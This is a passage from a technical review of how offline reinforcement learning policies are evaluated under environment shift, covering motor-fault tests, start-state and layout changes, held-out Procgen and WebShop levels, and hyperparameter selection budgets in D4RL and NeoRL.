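(For Hopper with medium-expert data, the published averages under the two faults are 1,262 and 700, but the individual results average 1,359 and 462.)

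The evolved fault reversed the ranking of the three datasets on every robot. Policies trained on expert data had the highest average return in normal conditions and the lowest under the fault, while those trained on medium data went from lowest to highest. A developer who chose among these datasets by their scores in normal conditions would have picked the policies most vulnerable to the fault.

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable than online ones, mainly because of offline training itself. The expert-data results support this on HalfCheetah and Ant, but hardly on Hopper. The medium-data results do not support it, because those policies were also trained offline and kept at least as large a share of their return as the online policies on all three robots. On Hopper and Ant, their absolute return under the evolved fault was also higher.

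Ayabe and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to coverage. Medium and medium-expert data contain a wider range of states and actions than expert data, so they give a policy more imperfect situations to learn from. This probably explains some of the gain, but it can't explain all the results. The medium-expert dataset covers everything that the medium dataset does, so policies trained on it should be at least as robust as those trained on medium data. Yet on average they did worse under the evolved fault on every robot.

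The slower gait in the medium data is another possible cause, since it may help with a faulty motor as it might on a wet floor. The HalfCheetah results fit this explanation well, because the online and medium-data policies were both much slower than the expert-data policies and kept almost the same share of their return as each other. Comparing offline and online policies that run at the same speed could separate the two causes.

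Averages under random faults can also mislead. On Hopper, TD3+BC trained on expert data averaged 3,597 in normal conditions, with a standard deviation of 93, and 2,027 under random faults, with a standard deviation of 1,394. Some faults were probably almost harmless while others made the robot fall early, so few episodes may have scored near the average. Results also depend on the size of the fault. Ant policies trained on expert data scored −1,280 under the evolved fault when the limit was 0.5, and 1,689 when it was 0.3.

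### Why altered recordings did not help

Training with faults often makes online learners more robust, so Ayabe and colleagues tried an offline equivalent. They applied random or evolved faults to the actions in the expert recordings and trained new policies on the altered recordings. Random faults made no consistent difference. Evolved faults sharply reduced performance even in normal conditions, where the average return fell from 2,533 to 454 on Hopper and from 10,814 to 857 on HalfCheetah.

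The altered datasets changed the actions but kept the old rewards and next states, so they describe events that never happened. Relabelling only the rewards, as in the jumping task from MOPO, does not cause this problem.

Suppose a recorded command was 0.5 and the fault reduces a motor to 70%. The altered dataset lists the command as 0.35, together with the movement that 0.5 produced. A policy that imitates this dataset commands 0.35, and the faulty motor delivers 0.245. To compensate for the fault, the policy should have commanded about 0.71. A policy trained by imitation therefore learns to add the fault to its own commands instead of correcting for it. This fits the finding that policies trained with evolved faults earned more on average under random faults than in normal conditions, since a random fault may sometimes cancel part of the fault the policy has learned.

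The failure is evidence against altering data this way, but not against training on recordings of a robot with an actual faulty motor. Ayabe and colleagues consider such recordings impractical to collect. They are easy to make in a simulator, but if the test uses the same fault, it no longer measures how the policy handles a shift between training and test conditions.

### Faults that the data and the test share

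A test can look difficult without containing any shift. V-D4RL shows the difference clearly because Lu and colleagues trained DrQ+BC on entirely clean recordings and on entirely distracted ones. At the low level of distraction, the running robot scored:

| | Clean test | Test with the same distraction |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean recordings** | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| **Distracted recordings** | 4.2 | 86.6 |

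The score of 86.6 is nominal because the test images had the same visual distraction as the recordings. The score of 4.2 comes from a test with clean images, so it measures a shift. Removing the distraction did nearly as much harm as adding it.

Delays need the same check. *RL Unplugged*, a collection of offline datasets that Gulcehre and colleagues released in 2020, includes tasks from the Real-World RL suite, which adds difficulties such as delayed signals and sensor noise to simulated robots. The data for these tasks comes from robots that already have these difficulties, and the standard test uses the same settings. A good score shows that an algorithm can learn from such data, but not that a policy trained without delays could cope with them.

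A researcher can test a delay as a shift by keeping the nominal recordings and making the simulator execute an old command, $a'_t = a_{t-k}$, where $k$ is the delay in steps. Ayabe and colleagues mention that such delays are common in real legged robots, although they did not test them. Unlike a weak motor, a delay makes the robot's next state depend on earlier commands that it has not yet carried out. A policy that receives only the current state does not have that information, so even a policy designed for the delay would need a memory of its recent actions.

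Partial overlap between training and test conditions is harder to spot. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues added random errors to the recorded states and to the policies' observations during testing. The training errors affected 30% of the states and reached one standard deviation, while the test errors affected every observation. The amount of noise differed, but the policies had already seen noisy states in training. A test of entirely unfamiliar sensor noise would require training the policies on clean recordings.

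## Changing start states and layouts

A test can take a policy outside its data without changing the physics, sensors or motors. The tester can start the robot somewhere new, push it off course or rearrange the maze. Even in ordinary tests, policies reach states that are missing from the data, so it helps to know first how much those states harm performance there.

### Unfamiliar states in an unchanged simulator

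Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared a policy's actions with those of a near-optimal expert $\pi^*$ and averaged the squared difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[(\pi(s) - \pi^*(s))^2\right]$$

They took this average over three sets of states. The training error uses the states in the training data, the validation error uses held-out states from the same dataset, and the evaluation error uses the states the policy visits when it runs.

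Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six D4RL tasks from AntMaze, FrankaKitchen and Adroit, then continued training them online in the same simulator. In many of the tasks, the online training reduced only the evaluation error, which was also the best predictor of performance. The training and validation errors often stayed flat. They conclude that offline methods may already do about as well as they can on recorded states, and that performance often depends mainly on how the policy acts in other states.

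The evidence is stronger for the claim about unrecorded states. The training error would also stay flat if the policy still acted poorly in some recorded states but had stopped visiting them. And a policy that takes a different but equally good route has a large error by this measure. Still, these policies acted badly in unfamiliar states when nothing about the environment had changed. A start-state test therefore needs a run from the ordinary start for comparison, because some of the failures would have happened even without the changed start.

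Leaving the states in the dataset does not always lower a policy's score much. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained CQL and TD3+BC on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data and collected 50,000 states from each policy. Both policies reached states outside the dataset, and a value function from a fully trained online agent gave these states extremely low values. Yet TD3+BC's published score on this dataset is 90.7, close to the 91.7 of the paper's own algorithm, SCAS, which stayed almost entirely within the data. TD3+BC may have left the data only rarely, or the value function may have been wrong about states that its agent seldom visited.

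Park and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem. They recorded expert policies with different amounts of noise added to their actions, in a large AntMaze task and in Adroit's pen task. Noisier recordings generally produced better policies, because they covered more states, even though the recorded actions were worse. Another remedy works during the test. After the policy picks an action, the software moves that action in the direction of higher estimated value:

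$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

This improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested. It can help only where $Q$ extrapolates better than the policy does. In one variant, the policy's parameters keep changing in response to the states it encounters, so testers have to switch that variant off to get a zero-shot result.

### Starting outside the recorded states

D4RL's walking robots begin every episode in nearly the same upright pose. A researcher can start them in a different state by resetting the simulator and then calling its `set_state` function with other joint positions and velocities. This changes $d_0$ but not $P$ or $O$.

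The dataset may already cover a new start state well. In AntMaze, a robot moved to another corridor may be somewhere it often walked in the data, but the data probably include few states where it lies on its back. The distance from the new start to the nearest recorded state is a rough measure of how unfamiliar the start is. The robot also has to be able to recover from the new start, so it can't be a position that the simulator already counts as a fall.

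The choice of start and goal can affect a policy's score even when similar ones appear in the training data. According to *Planning Transformer* (2024), the standard AntMaze test always starts at the bottom left with the goal at the top right, although the "diverse" recordings contain random starts and goals. The paper's policies did better with this fixed goal than with random goals because the robot was biased towards the top right corner, so their standard scores partly reflect that bias.

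Mao and colleagues created an unfamiliar start by deleting data. They used `maze2d-open`, a task in which the learner moves a ball across an open floor measuring 3 by 5 units, to a goal at (2, 3). They removed every transition that touched the rectangle between (0, 0) and (1.5, 2.5), which is a quarter of the floor, and trained six algorithms on the rest. The test episodes started at random points inside the deleted rectangle. The results below, for IQL and SCAS, are averages over 1,000 episodes and five seeds:

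| | IQL | SCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to leave the deleted region | 37.7 ± 6.7 | 22.8 ± 3.1 |
| Normalised score | 335.0 ± 114.9 | 571.9 ± 2.7 |

Scores can go far above 100 because Maze2D's reference controller is much worse than the best possible policy. IQL's large standard deviation suggests that some of its training runs performed much better than others.

Deleting data works well for this test because the floor and the physics are the same everywhere, so only the missing recordings make the region unfamiliar. A researcher can also train the same algorithm on the complete dataset to measure how much the deletion reduces performance. The published comparison lacks this baseline, so part of IQL's deficit may be unrelated to the missing region.

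The position of the goal is another weakness. It lies just beyond the inner corner of the deleted rectangle, so a policy that heads for the goal leaves the rectangle quickly, whether or not it has learned to return to recorded states. Placing the goal inside the rectangle would distinguish heading for the goal from returning to recorded states, because a policy that left the rectangle would then move away from the goal.

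### Pushing the robot off course

In another test, Mao and colleagues disturbed the robot during the episode. They trained policies on standard D4RL datasets, then added Gaussian noise of magnitude 0.5 to the executed actions for a set number of steps per episode, using more noisy steps for a more severe test. This noise is substantial because D4RL's walking robots accept commands between −1 and 1. The researchers compared SCAS with TD3+BC, CQL and SDC, an earlier method that also trains the policy to return to recorded states. Over five seeds, SCAS performed best at every level of disturbance, and its performance fell less than that of the others as the level rose.

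The noise alters the executed action, as a motor fault does, but it need not last the whole episode. Once it stops, the robot is back under nominal physics in a state that resulted partly from the noise. The episode's return therefore reflects the policy's normal performance, its tolerance of the noise and its recovery afterwards. A policy with a high nominal score could lead at every noise level without being any better at recovering, so SCAS's smaller drops in score are better evidence of recovery than its lead. If the noisy steps are spread over the episode, the robot has no noise-free period in which to recover, and the test mostly measures tolerance to motor noise. Mao and colleagues describe the severity only by the number of noisy steps, not by their timing.

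A tester who wants to isolate recovery could do the following:

1. Run the frozen policy normally for a few hundred steps and save the simulator's state.
2. Add noise for a fixed number of consecutive steps, then stop.
3. Record whether the robot falls, how long it takes to get back near recorded states and how much reward it earns after the noise ends.
4. Return to the saved state and run the policy without the noise, for comparison.

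The same noise can leave robots running two policies in different positions. To compare only how well the policies recover, the tester can use `set_state` to put both robots in the same disturbed position.

SCAS prepares for such situations during training. It takes a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ and adds a little noise to $s$, which gives a nearby state $\hat s$. A learned model $M$ predicts where the policy's action would lead from $\hat s$, and the training penalises the distance between that prediction and the recorded next state:

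$$e^{\alpha\,(V(s') - V(s))}\;\lVert M(\hat s, \pi(\hat s)) - s' \rVert^2$$

SCAS gives more weight to recorded steps that led to more valuable states, so the policy learns to steer towards good recorded states. The training noise has a standard deviation of only 0.003, on readings that the researchers had rescaled for most datasets. The test almost certainly pushes the robot much further than that, so SCAS was not trained on disturbances as large as those in the test. This makes its result stronger than one from a robustness test that uses the same kind of disturbance as training, as in the experiments with RORL.

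An older approach applies pessimism directly to unfamiliar states. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, trained several models of the dynamics and treated disagreement among them as a sign that a state was missing from the data. Their algorithm lowers the estimated values of such states and raises those of recorded ones, so that the agent avoids unfamiliar states or finds its way back. To find its way back, however, the agent needs estimates that increase toward the recorded states, because a low value at its current state doesn't help it choose an action. The recordings don't include the rewards it would earn on the way.

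### New mazes for the same robot

*ODRL* includes 18 altered AntMaze maps, six in each of three sizes. The walls are in different places, but the robot, its starting position and the goal are the same as in the original maze. The robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. For each new map, the benchmark provides 10,000 transitions, or about eight minutes of walking, from a mixture of successful and failed attempts. It scores only performance in the new map, so this is a target-data test.

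A zero-shot test on a changed layout would be easy to run but hard to interpret. An AntMaze policy observes the ant's position and joints but not the walls, so a policy trained only in the old maze has no information about a new wall until the ant walks into it. The policy will probably succeed only if its usual route is still open, so the result would depend mostly on which walls the designer moved.

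Xia and colleagues tested their algorithm, LoDADA, on the six medium-sized maps, using both target data and recordings from the original maze. With the "play" recordings, it scored a total of 398.8 across the six maps (about 66 per map), 5.3% more than the next best method. It had the best score on three maps and the second best on two. They report that earlier methods performed less consistently across layouts. However, LoDADA's total lead was small enough that a different choice of six maps could have produced a different winner.

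### Levels held out for testing

A zero-shot layout test measures learning only if the policy can observe the layout and its training data contain enough layouts for it to learn how to respond to them. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) built datasets that meet both conditions in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their test is the closest equivalent in offline reinforcement learning to a held-out test set in supervised learning.

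The experiments used two simulators, Procgen and WebShop. Procgen is a set of 16 two-dimensional video games in which a program generates the levels. In the maze game, for example, each level has different walls. The policy receives the screen image as input. WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. The policy receives a written request, such as one for a blue electric foot grinder under 50 dollars, and has to find, customise and buy a suitable item.

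| | Procgen | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between training and test | Start state and dynamics, including the layout | Start state and reward, through the request |
| Training set | 200 levels | 398 requests |
| Validation set | 50 levels | 54 requests |
| Test set | 100 levels | 500 requests |
| Expert or human data | 1 million or 10 million transitions | 452 human demonstrations |
| Other data | 1 million mixed or 25 million suboptimal transitions | 100 to 10,000 suboptimal trajectories |

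The Procgen recordings came from agents trained online with PPO. The mixed dataset combined recordings from an expert agent and from an earlier version of that agent that performed half as well. Mediratta and colleagues used the validation levels to choose hyperparameters and scored the final policies on the test levels.

One study compared six offline methods on Procgen: behavioural cloning, three methods that learn values (BCQ, CQL and IQL), and two sequence models (Decision Transformer and a transformer version of behavioural cloning). With expert data, behavioural cloning did best on both training and test levels. The sequence models came close to it on training levels but did much worse on test levels. All six methods did worse than PPO on both sets of levels. Behavioural cloning also did best on the test levels with mixed data, although learning values should help most when some of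 the recorded behaviour is poor.

To check their implementations, the researchers also trained and tested the algorithms on one level at a time. With expert data, most of the offline methods matched PPO on most games. With mixed data, the methods that learn values generally did at least as well as behavioural cloning, which agrees with earlier work. The same algorithms can therefore rank differently depending on whether the test uses one environment or many, so a result on a single D4RL simulator can't show how they would rank across many environments.

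With mixed data, the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test performance) was about the same for all the methods. Behavioural cloning was therefore ahead on new levels mainly because it had learned the training levels better. IQL did badly even on the training levels.

PPO and the offline methods differ in their training data as well as their learning rules. PPO trained for 25 million steps, which included the results of its own mistakes. The expert dataset contains only a million transitions from the finished agent, which probably made few mistakes. PPO's lead shows what an agent can achieve by practising on the training levels, but some of that lead may come from the amount and variety of experience.

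On WebShop, the researchers tested behavioural cloning, CQL and BCQ with the human demonstrations. Behavioural cloning had the highest average score on both training and test requests. BCQ bought exactly the right product slightly more often on training requests, but behavioural cloning did so most often on test requests. Longer training raised all three methods' scores on training requests but eventually lowered them on new ones, as in ordinary overfitting.

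Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels. A good score is evidence that a policy can handle more levels of that kind, but not that it can handle different gravity or a type of obstacle the generator never produces. Held-out test sets in supervised learning have the same limit.

### More levels against more data

Mediratta and colleagues then varied the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000, keeping each dataset at one million transitions. Performance on new levels rose markedly for all the offline methods, while performance on training levels changed little. In a separate experiment, they kept the 200 levels and increased the data from one million to 10 million transitions. Training and test performance both rose slightly, and the gap between them stayed almost constant. These results suggest that recording data in more buildings would help a robot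 that will work in many buildings more than making more recordings in each.

The result is more striking given the sizes of the datasets. A million transitions spread over 200 levels average 5,000 per level, but over 100,000 levels they average only 10. That is probably too few to complete most levels, so the 100,000-level dataset may not contain every level in its range.

However, for each number of levels, the researchers trained new PPO agents on those levels and used them to record the data, so the behaviour policy changed along with the levels. An agent trained on 100,000 levels needs more general habits, which are also better to imitate, than one trained on 200, which may have learned tricks that suit only those levels. Recording one widely trained agent on 200 levels and then on 100,000 would separate the effect of the levels from the effect of the agent.

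### Whether pessimism prevents generalisation

Behavioural cloning, which doesn't estimate values, did better on new levels than three methods that use pessimistic value estimates. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that generalisation depends less on the amount of pessimism than on its structure, meaning whether it treats equivalent situations alike.

The test environment is a simulated arm with two joints. Its shoulder is fixed at a point on a circle, and its hand has to reach the centre. Training uses four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and the test uses positions all around the circle. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint torques are best, so a policy that ignores the rotation will work at all of them.

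Suppose a pessimistic value function subtracts 10 from every action's value at all four positions. This symmetric penalty leaves the best action unchanged and does not make the values depend on position. If the penalty is asymmetric, meaning larger at some positions than at others, perhaps because the data cover them less well, the network may learn that position matters and act wrongly at new positions. Weltevrede and colleagues prove two results for infinitely wide neural networks. With symmetric pessimism of any size, the policy is very likely to be optimal at the new positions, provided the best action's value exceeds the others by enough. In some problems, mild asymmetric pessimism is certain to generalise worse than far stronger symmetric pessimism.

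To test this on networks of ordinary size, they trained networks to reproduce prepared sets of pessimistic values. The size of the pessimism is the largest difference between a true value and its pessimistic estimate. The table gives average returns over 50 seeds, on a scale where the best return is about 1:

| Size of pessimism | Symmetric, training positions | Symmetric, test positions | Asymmetric, training positions | Asymmetric, test positions |
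|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The clearest comparison is at size 1, where both kinds of network were perfect in training, but one returned 0.99 in the test and the other 0.68. At size 10, the asymmetric network also failed at the training positions, so poor generalisation explains only part of its low test result.

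These networks copied values that the researchers had prepared. An offline learner has to estimate its own, and uneven data can make its pessimism uneven. In a further experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on recordings from a single shoulder position and used copies of the observations rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. One method simply added the rotated copies to the training data. Another trained on the original data and penalised the policy network whenever it gave different outputs for an observation and its rotated copy. The average test returns over 20 seeds were:

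| Recordings | No rotated copies | Copies added to the data | Penalty for different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The penalty helped most when the recorded behaviour was poor, and CQL gave similar results. In both methods, the designer builds in the assumption that rotation doesn't matter, which the learner could not have derived from recordings from one position. Specifying in advance how slippery a floor might be helps a learner in the same way.

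The experiments show that strong pessimism doesn't always prevent generalisation, but they don't explain the results on Procgen. No simple rotation turns one Procgen maze into another, and a designer may not know which features of a level the policy can safely ignore. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple environment and two algorithms, and that random changes to the observations, such as added noise, may not work as well as true symmetries. Varying the strength of CQL's penalty while keeping the Procgen levels and recordings fixed would test more directly whether pessimism limited CQL's performance there.

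## Choosing a policy without tuning on the test environment

Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the strength of CQL's penalty, are settings that the developer picks before training starts. Developers usually train one policy for each of several values, run all the policies in the simulator and keep the best. In D4RL, the same simulator then produces the final score, so the test environment supplies both the recordings used for training and the results used to choose which policy to publish.

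Hospitals and factories could not use this procedure, because offline learning is supposed to avoid running bad candidate policies on the real system.

### D4RL's split between tuning and measurement

Fu and colleagues expected this problem. They warned that extensive tuning in the simulator gives people too optimistic an idea of how a policy will do when nobody can run trials first. Their remedy was to allow tuning on some tasks and measure performance on others:

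| Family | Tasks for tuning | Tasks for the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | HalfCheetah, Walker2d | Hopper, Ant |
| Adroit hand | Pen, door | Hammer, moving a ball |
| Maze2D and AntMaze | The standard mazes | Separate evaluation versions |

Under this rule, a developer might choose a penalty strength on HalfCheetah's medium data and then use the same value for Hopper's medium data. The split does not cover FrankaKitchen, Flow or CARLA.

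The rule works only if good settings carry over from one robot to another. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *NeoRL* that someone with a real system may have no similar environment to tune in. Settings may also carry over badly. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), a reimplementation of COMBO, a model-based method, scored 72.2 on HalfCheetah's medium data and 3.1 on Hopper's. Other settings might have worked better on Hopper, but a developer who had tested only on HalfCheetah would have had no reason to try them.

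The split does not seem to have become normal practice. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, write that most comparisons still report the best hyperparameters found by running policies online, often without saying how many the researchers tried. Three years later, Jackson and colleagues say the same of many papers. Neither paper counts how often this happens, so these are informed impressions. Individual papers also differ. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) keeps its two main coefficients at 1.0 for every dataset. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists settings that change from one D4RL dataset to the next, including the Hopper datasets that the split reserves for the final score, which suggests, but doesn't prove, tuning on those datasets.

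### Counting the policies that someone runs

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov propose to allow trial runs but report how many there were. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the recorded episodes into a training set and a validation set.
2. Draw $N$ hyperparameter settings and train a policy with each.
3. Choose $B$ of the $N$ policies, either at random or with an estimate based on the validation set.
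4. Run those $B$ policies in the test environment and keep the best.

$B$ is the online evaluation budget. A budget of 1 allows no comparison between policies, and the usual practice amounts to $B = N$.

If the choice in step 3 is random, one round of $N$ results is enough to calculate the expected score for every smaller budget. With the returns sorted so that $V_1 \le \dots \le V_N$, the expected best of $B$ different policies is

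$$\sum_{i=B}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{B-1}}{\binom{N}{B}}\, V_i$$

The fraction is the probability that policy $i$ is the best of those chosen. (The formula in the paper lets the same policy come up twice, but the published results for Hopper match the version here.)

Behavioural cloning on Hopper shows how this works. The results came from Qin and colleagues, who had tried three settings, and the published averages imply returns of about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. With a budget of 1, the expected return is their mean, 1,794. With a budget of 2, there are three possible pairs, and the better policy earns 1,813 in one pair and 2,179 in the other two, for an average of 2,057. With a budget of 3, the developer always finds the best of the three.

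The table compares cloning with CQL, with MOPO and with PLAS, a method that restricts the policy to actions like the recorded ones:

| Method | Settings tried | $B=1$ | $B=2$ | $B=3$ | $B=4$ | $B=8$ | $B=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,096 | 2,316 | – |
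| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 46 | 78 |

A conventional results table would show CQL ahead of cloning by 653, but that lead depends on running many candidate policies. A developer who could run only four policies would do slightly better with cloning, and one who could run only one would get almost the same return from either method.

The comparison is slightly unfair to cloning, since trying more than three settings might have improved its best result too. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore ran further experiments in simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control, using the same number of settings for cloning, CQL and TD3+BC. Cloning was again competitive when the budget was small.

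Their budget is the number of policies tested, and they assume that the developer can measure each one accurately. In the further experiments, they averaged each policy's return over 100 episodes, which may be too many to run on a real robot. The expected best return also excludes any damage that the rejected policies did during their trials, and Kurenkov and Kolesnikov accept that this limits its use where failures are dangerous.

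### Counting episodes instead

Jackson and colleagues count the individual episodes. They first distinguish four settings that papers often run together:

| Setting | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Train one policy | No changes |
| Selection before deployment | Train several policies, run a limited number of trials and pick one | No changes |
| Selection after deployment | Train several policies | Switch between them according to their results |
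| Offline-to-online | Train one policy | Continue training it |

"Zero-shot" here means that nobody tests policies in the target environment before deployment. The term does not imply that the environment has changed, as it does in a zero-shot shifted test.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) gives an example of the zero-shot setting. A language model wrote a controller for Hopper from D4RL's medium-replay data without testing it in the simulator, and the researchers froze the controller before evaluating it. Two attempts at the same task produced different controllers because the language model chose different recorded behaviour to imitate. If researchers ran many attempts and published only the best, they would be selecting on the test environment again.

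Jackson and colleagues find that many papers use selection before deployment without saying so, and their protocol measures what that selection costs. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, and the range has to be the same for every dataset. Otherwise, a developer could narrow the range for each task and leave that tuning out of the count. The evaluation then goes as follows:

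1. Draw 20 settings at random from the range and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random.
4. Simulate a developer who tries them out one episode at a time. Each trial draws a single stored return. A bandit algorithm decides which policy to try next, favouring policies with a high average so far or few trials.
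5. After each trial, take the policy that currently looks best and record its true average return.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a total of 500 simulations and average the results.

The output is a curve of the score against the number of episodes used for selection. Feedback from single episodes matters because a developer with a real robot gets one noisy return per trial rather than the policy's average return.

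The researchers tested ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets: one each for Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, FrankaKitchen, Maze2D and AntMaze, and three for Adroit's pen task. No algorithm did well on all nine. ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC, scored best on five datasets for at least one number of trials, and IQL did so on four. Outside locomotion, the three model-based methods, MOPO, COMBO and MOReL, never ranked above sixth or beat behavioural cloning. Their developers originally tested them only on walking robots, so their hyperparameter ranges may suit only those robots.

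These results are less favourable to cloning than those of Kurenkov and Kolesnikov. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they used different recordings and the earlier one did not include ReBRAC or IQL. But it isn't safe to assume that cloning is generally best on a small budget.

The protocol covers the choice of hyperparameters but not the design of the algorithm. After seeing that ReBRAC and IQL led on the nine datasets, Jackson and colleagues combined parts of both into a new method, TD3-AWR. On the same nine datasets, TD3-AWR's curve stayed above ReBRAC's on six and above IQL's on seven. The improvement may well be real, but the test tasks had already influenced the design, so results on other datasets would be stronger evidence.

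### When more evaluation makes the choice worse

Some of the curves dip before they rise, even though more trials should help a developer choose. Jackson and colleagues traced this to what they call distractor policies. Among the ReBRAC policies they trained on Hopper's medium data, one group had a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum return, so a single lucky episode can make a distractor look better than a reliably good policy.

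Suppose that six of eight policies always score 90, while the other two score 100 in half of their episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 70. After one episode, the developer has tried only one policy and has to pick it. Three times out of four it is a steady one, so the expected true score is 85. After one episode with each policy, the developer picks a distractor whenever at least one of the two has scored 100, which happens 75% of the time. The expected score falls to

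$$0.75 \times 70 + 0.25 \times 90 = 75$$

Further episodes reveal the distractors' bad runs, and the expected score rises towards 90.

The dip is deeper when there are more candidates. With only three steady policies and one distractor, the expected score after one episode each would be 80 instead of 75. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of policies, and they advise limiting the number of candidates according to how many episodes are available.

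Distractors are probably a bigger problem when the test conditions change. The random motor faults described earlier made one Hopper policy's returns vary far more than usual, so a single episode with such faults is poor evidence of a policy's average return.

### NeoRL's offline validation

A developer who can't run any candidate policies has to choose one using only recorded data. Qin and colleagues built NeoRL to test the whole process of training policies offline, validating them offline, and then running the chosen one once. Its 52 tasks cover three walking robots, industrial control, stock trading, sales promotion, and energy management in buildings.

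NeoRL's recordings are narrower than most of D4RL's because companies rarely let a controller experiment. They can also be scarce. In Qin and colleagues' example of a power network, the controller acts every five minutes. If an episode lasts a week, a year of operation produces only about 52 episodes.

To imitate such data, they trained SAC agents and saved policies at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the expert's return. For most simulated tasks, these policies added some randomness to their actions about 20% of the time. At each level, three policies generated the training data and a fourth generated a validation set a tenth as large. Most tasks come with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training episodes.

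Algorithms gained less over the behaviour policy on this narrower data. On Hopper's medium data, CQL beat the behaviour policy by 54.6 points in D4RL but by 22.5 in NeoRL. The gain was larger in D4RL in 10 of 12 such comparisons, but the D4RL scores came from earlier papers, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap.

Qin and colleagues also compare each result with the working policy, the controller already in use, run without the added randomness. This baseline is stricter than the average recorded return, and it matches the decision a company faces, since a new policy that beats the noisy recording but not the existing controller is of no use to the company.

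They selected policies in three ways. The first was to run all the candidates and keep the best settings. The second, fitted Q evaluation, learns a value function for each candidate from the validation data and averages its estimates at the start states. The third was a form of the reweighting method described earlier for off-policy evaluation. The table gives average ranks among ten policies and algorithms, where 1 is best:

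| | Chosen by running candidates | Chosen by fitted Q evaluation | Chosen by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Working policy | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| Behavioural cloning | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |

CQL was clearly the best method when the developers could use trial runs to choose a policy. When they had to choose from recorded data, it fell behind both cloning and the controller that was already running. That controller was the same in all three columns, so its rank improved only because other methods did worse. CQL had produced good policies, but the offline estimates often failed to identify them.

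Both estimators sometimes gave high values to very poor policies and similar values to policies with very different returns. Qin and colleagues suggest designing estimators to rank the candidates correctly instead of predicting each one's return, since a developer needs only the ranking. But even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best candidate beats the working policy unless the ranking included that policy.

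In *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022) learn a model of the environment from logged data and test hyperparameters in it. Their agent keeps learning after deployment, so the model only has to identify settings that help the agent learn, which is easier than predicting how well a fixed policy will perform.

NeoRL makes policy selection more realistic, but it runs the final test in the same simulators that produced its data. Its Hopper scores, like D4RL's, are therefore nominal scores, measured under unchanged conditions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that NeoRL's robots have one more number in their state than D4RL's, so researchers can't create a shifted test simply by running a D4RL policy in NeoRL.

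Researchers can also use NeoRL's data for only some of its tasks. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), for example, uses only the three walking robots and the datasets of 1,000 episodes.

### What NeoRL-2 changed

In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) added difficulties they had met in industrial work. The benchmark has seven datasets from seven simulated tasks. Polixir Technologies, which curates the data, lists delayed effects in a pipeline and in blood-sugar control, strict safety limits for HalfCheetah, and very small datasets for nuclear fusion and rocket recovery. Gao and colleagues report that current methods often struggle to beat the behaviour policy. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports that its own method scores best on four of the seven datasets.

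In the RandomFrictionHopper task, the friction of the ground varies, and the robot can't control it. This variation is part of the task, and each dataset comes with a matching simulator for evaluation. If the recordings and the test use the same range of friction, the task doesn't test environment shift. A researcher could test for it by training on recordings from one range of friction and evaluating on another.

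### Tuning when the test environment changes

The same care is necessary when a test changes the environment, because trial runs in the changed environment carry information about the change. If a researcher trains candidates $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ on nominal data and publishes the one that does best under $P'$, the choice is

$$\pi_{\text{chosen}} = \arg\max_i\, J(\pi_i; P')$$

Each candidate's parameters depend only on nominal data, but the chosen policy also depends on $P'$.

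On the platform from the earlier example, suppose that one hyperparameter setting produces a policy that takes the fast route and another produces one that takes the safe route. Tuning in the nominal environment selects the fast route, which earns 10 there and 7.74 when each edge cell has a 5% chance of a slip. Tuning on the slippery platform selects the safe route, which earns 9. Reporting 9 as a zero-shot result would credit the algorithm with what the researcher learned from trials on the slippery platform. The result instead supports the adaptation claim that a developer can pick a suitable policy given some trials there.

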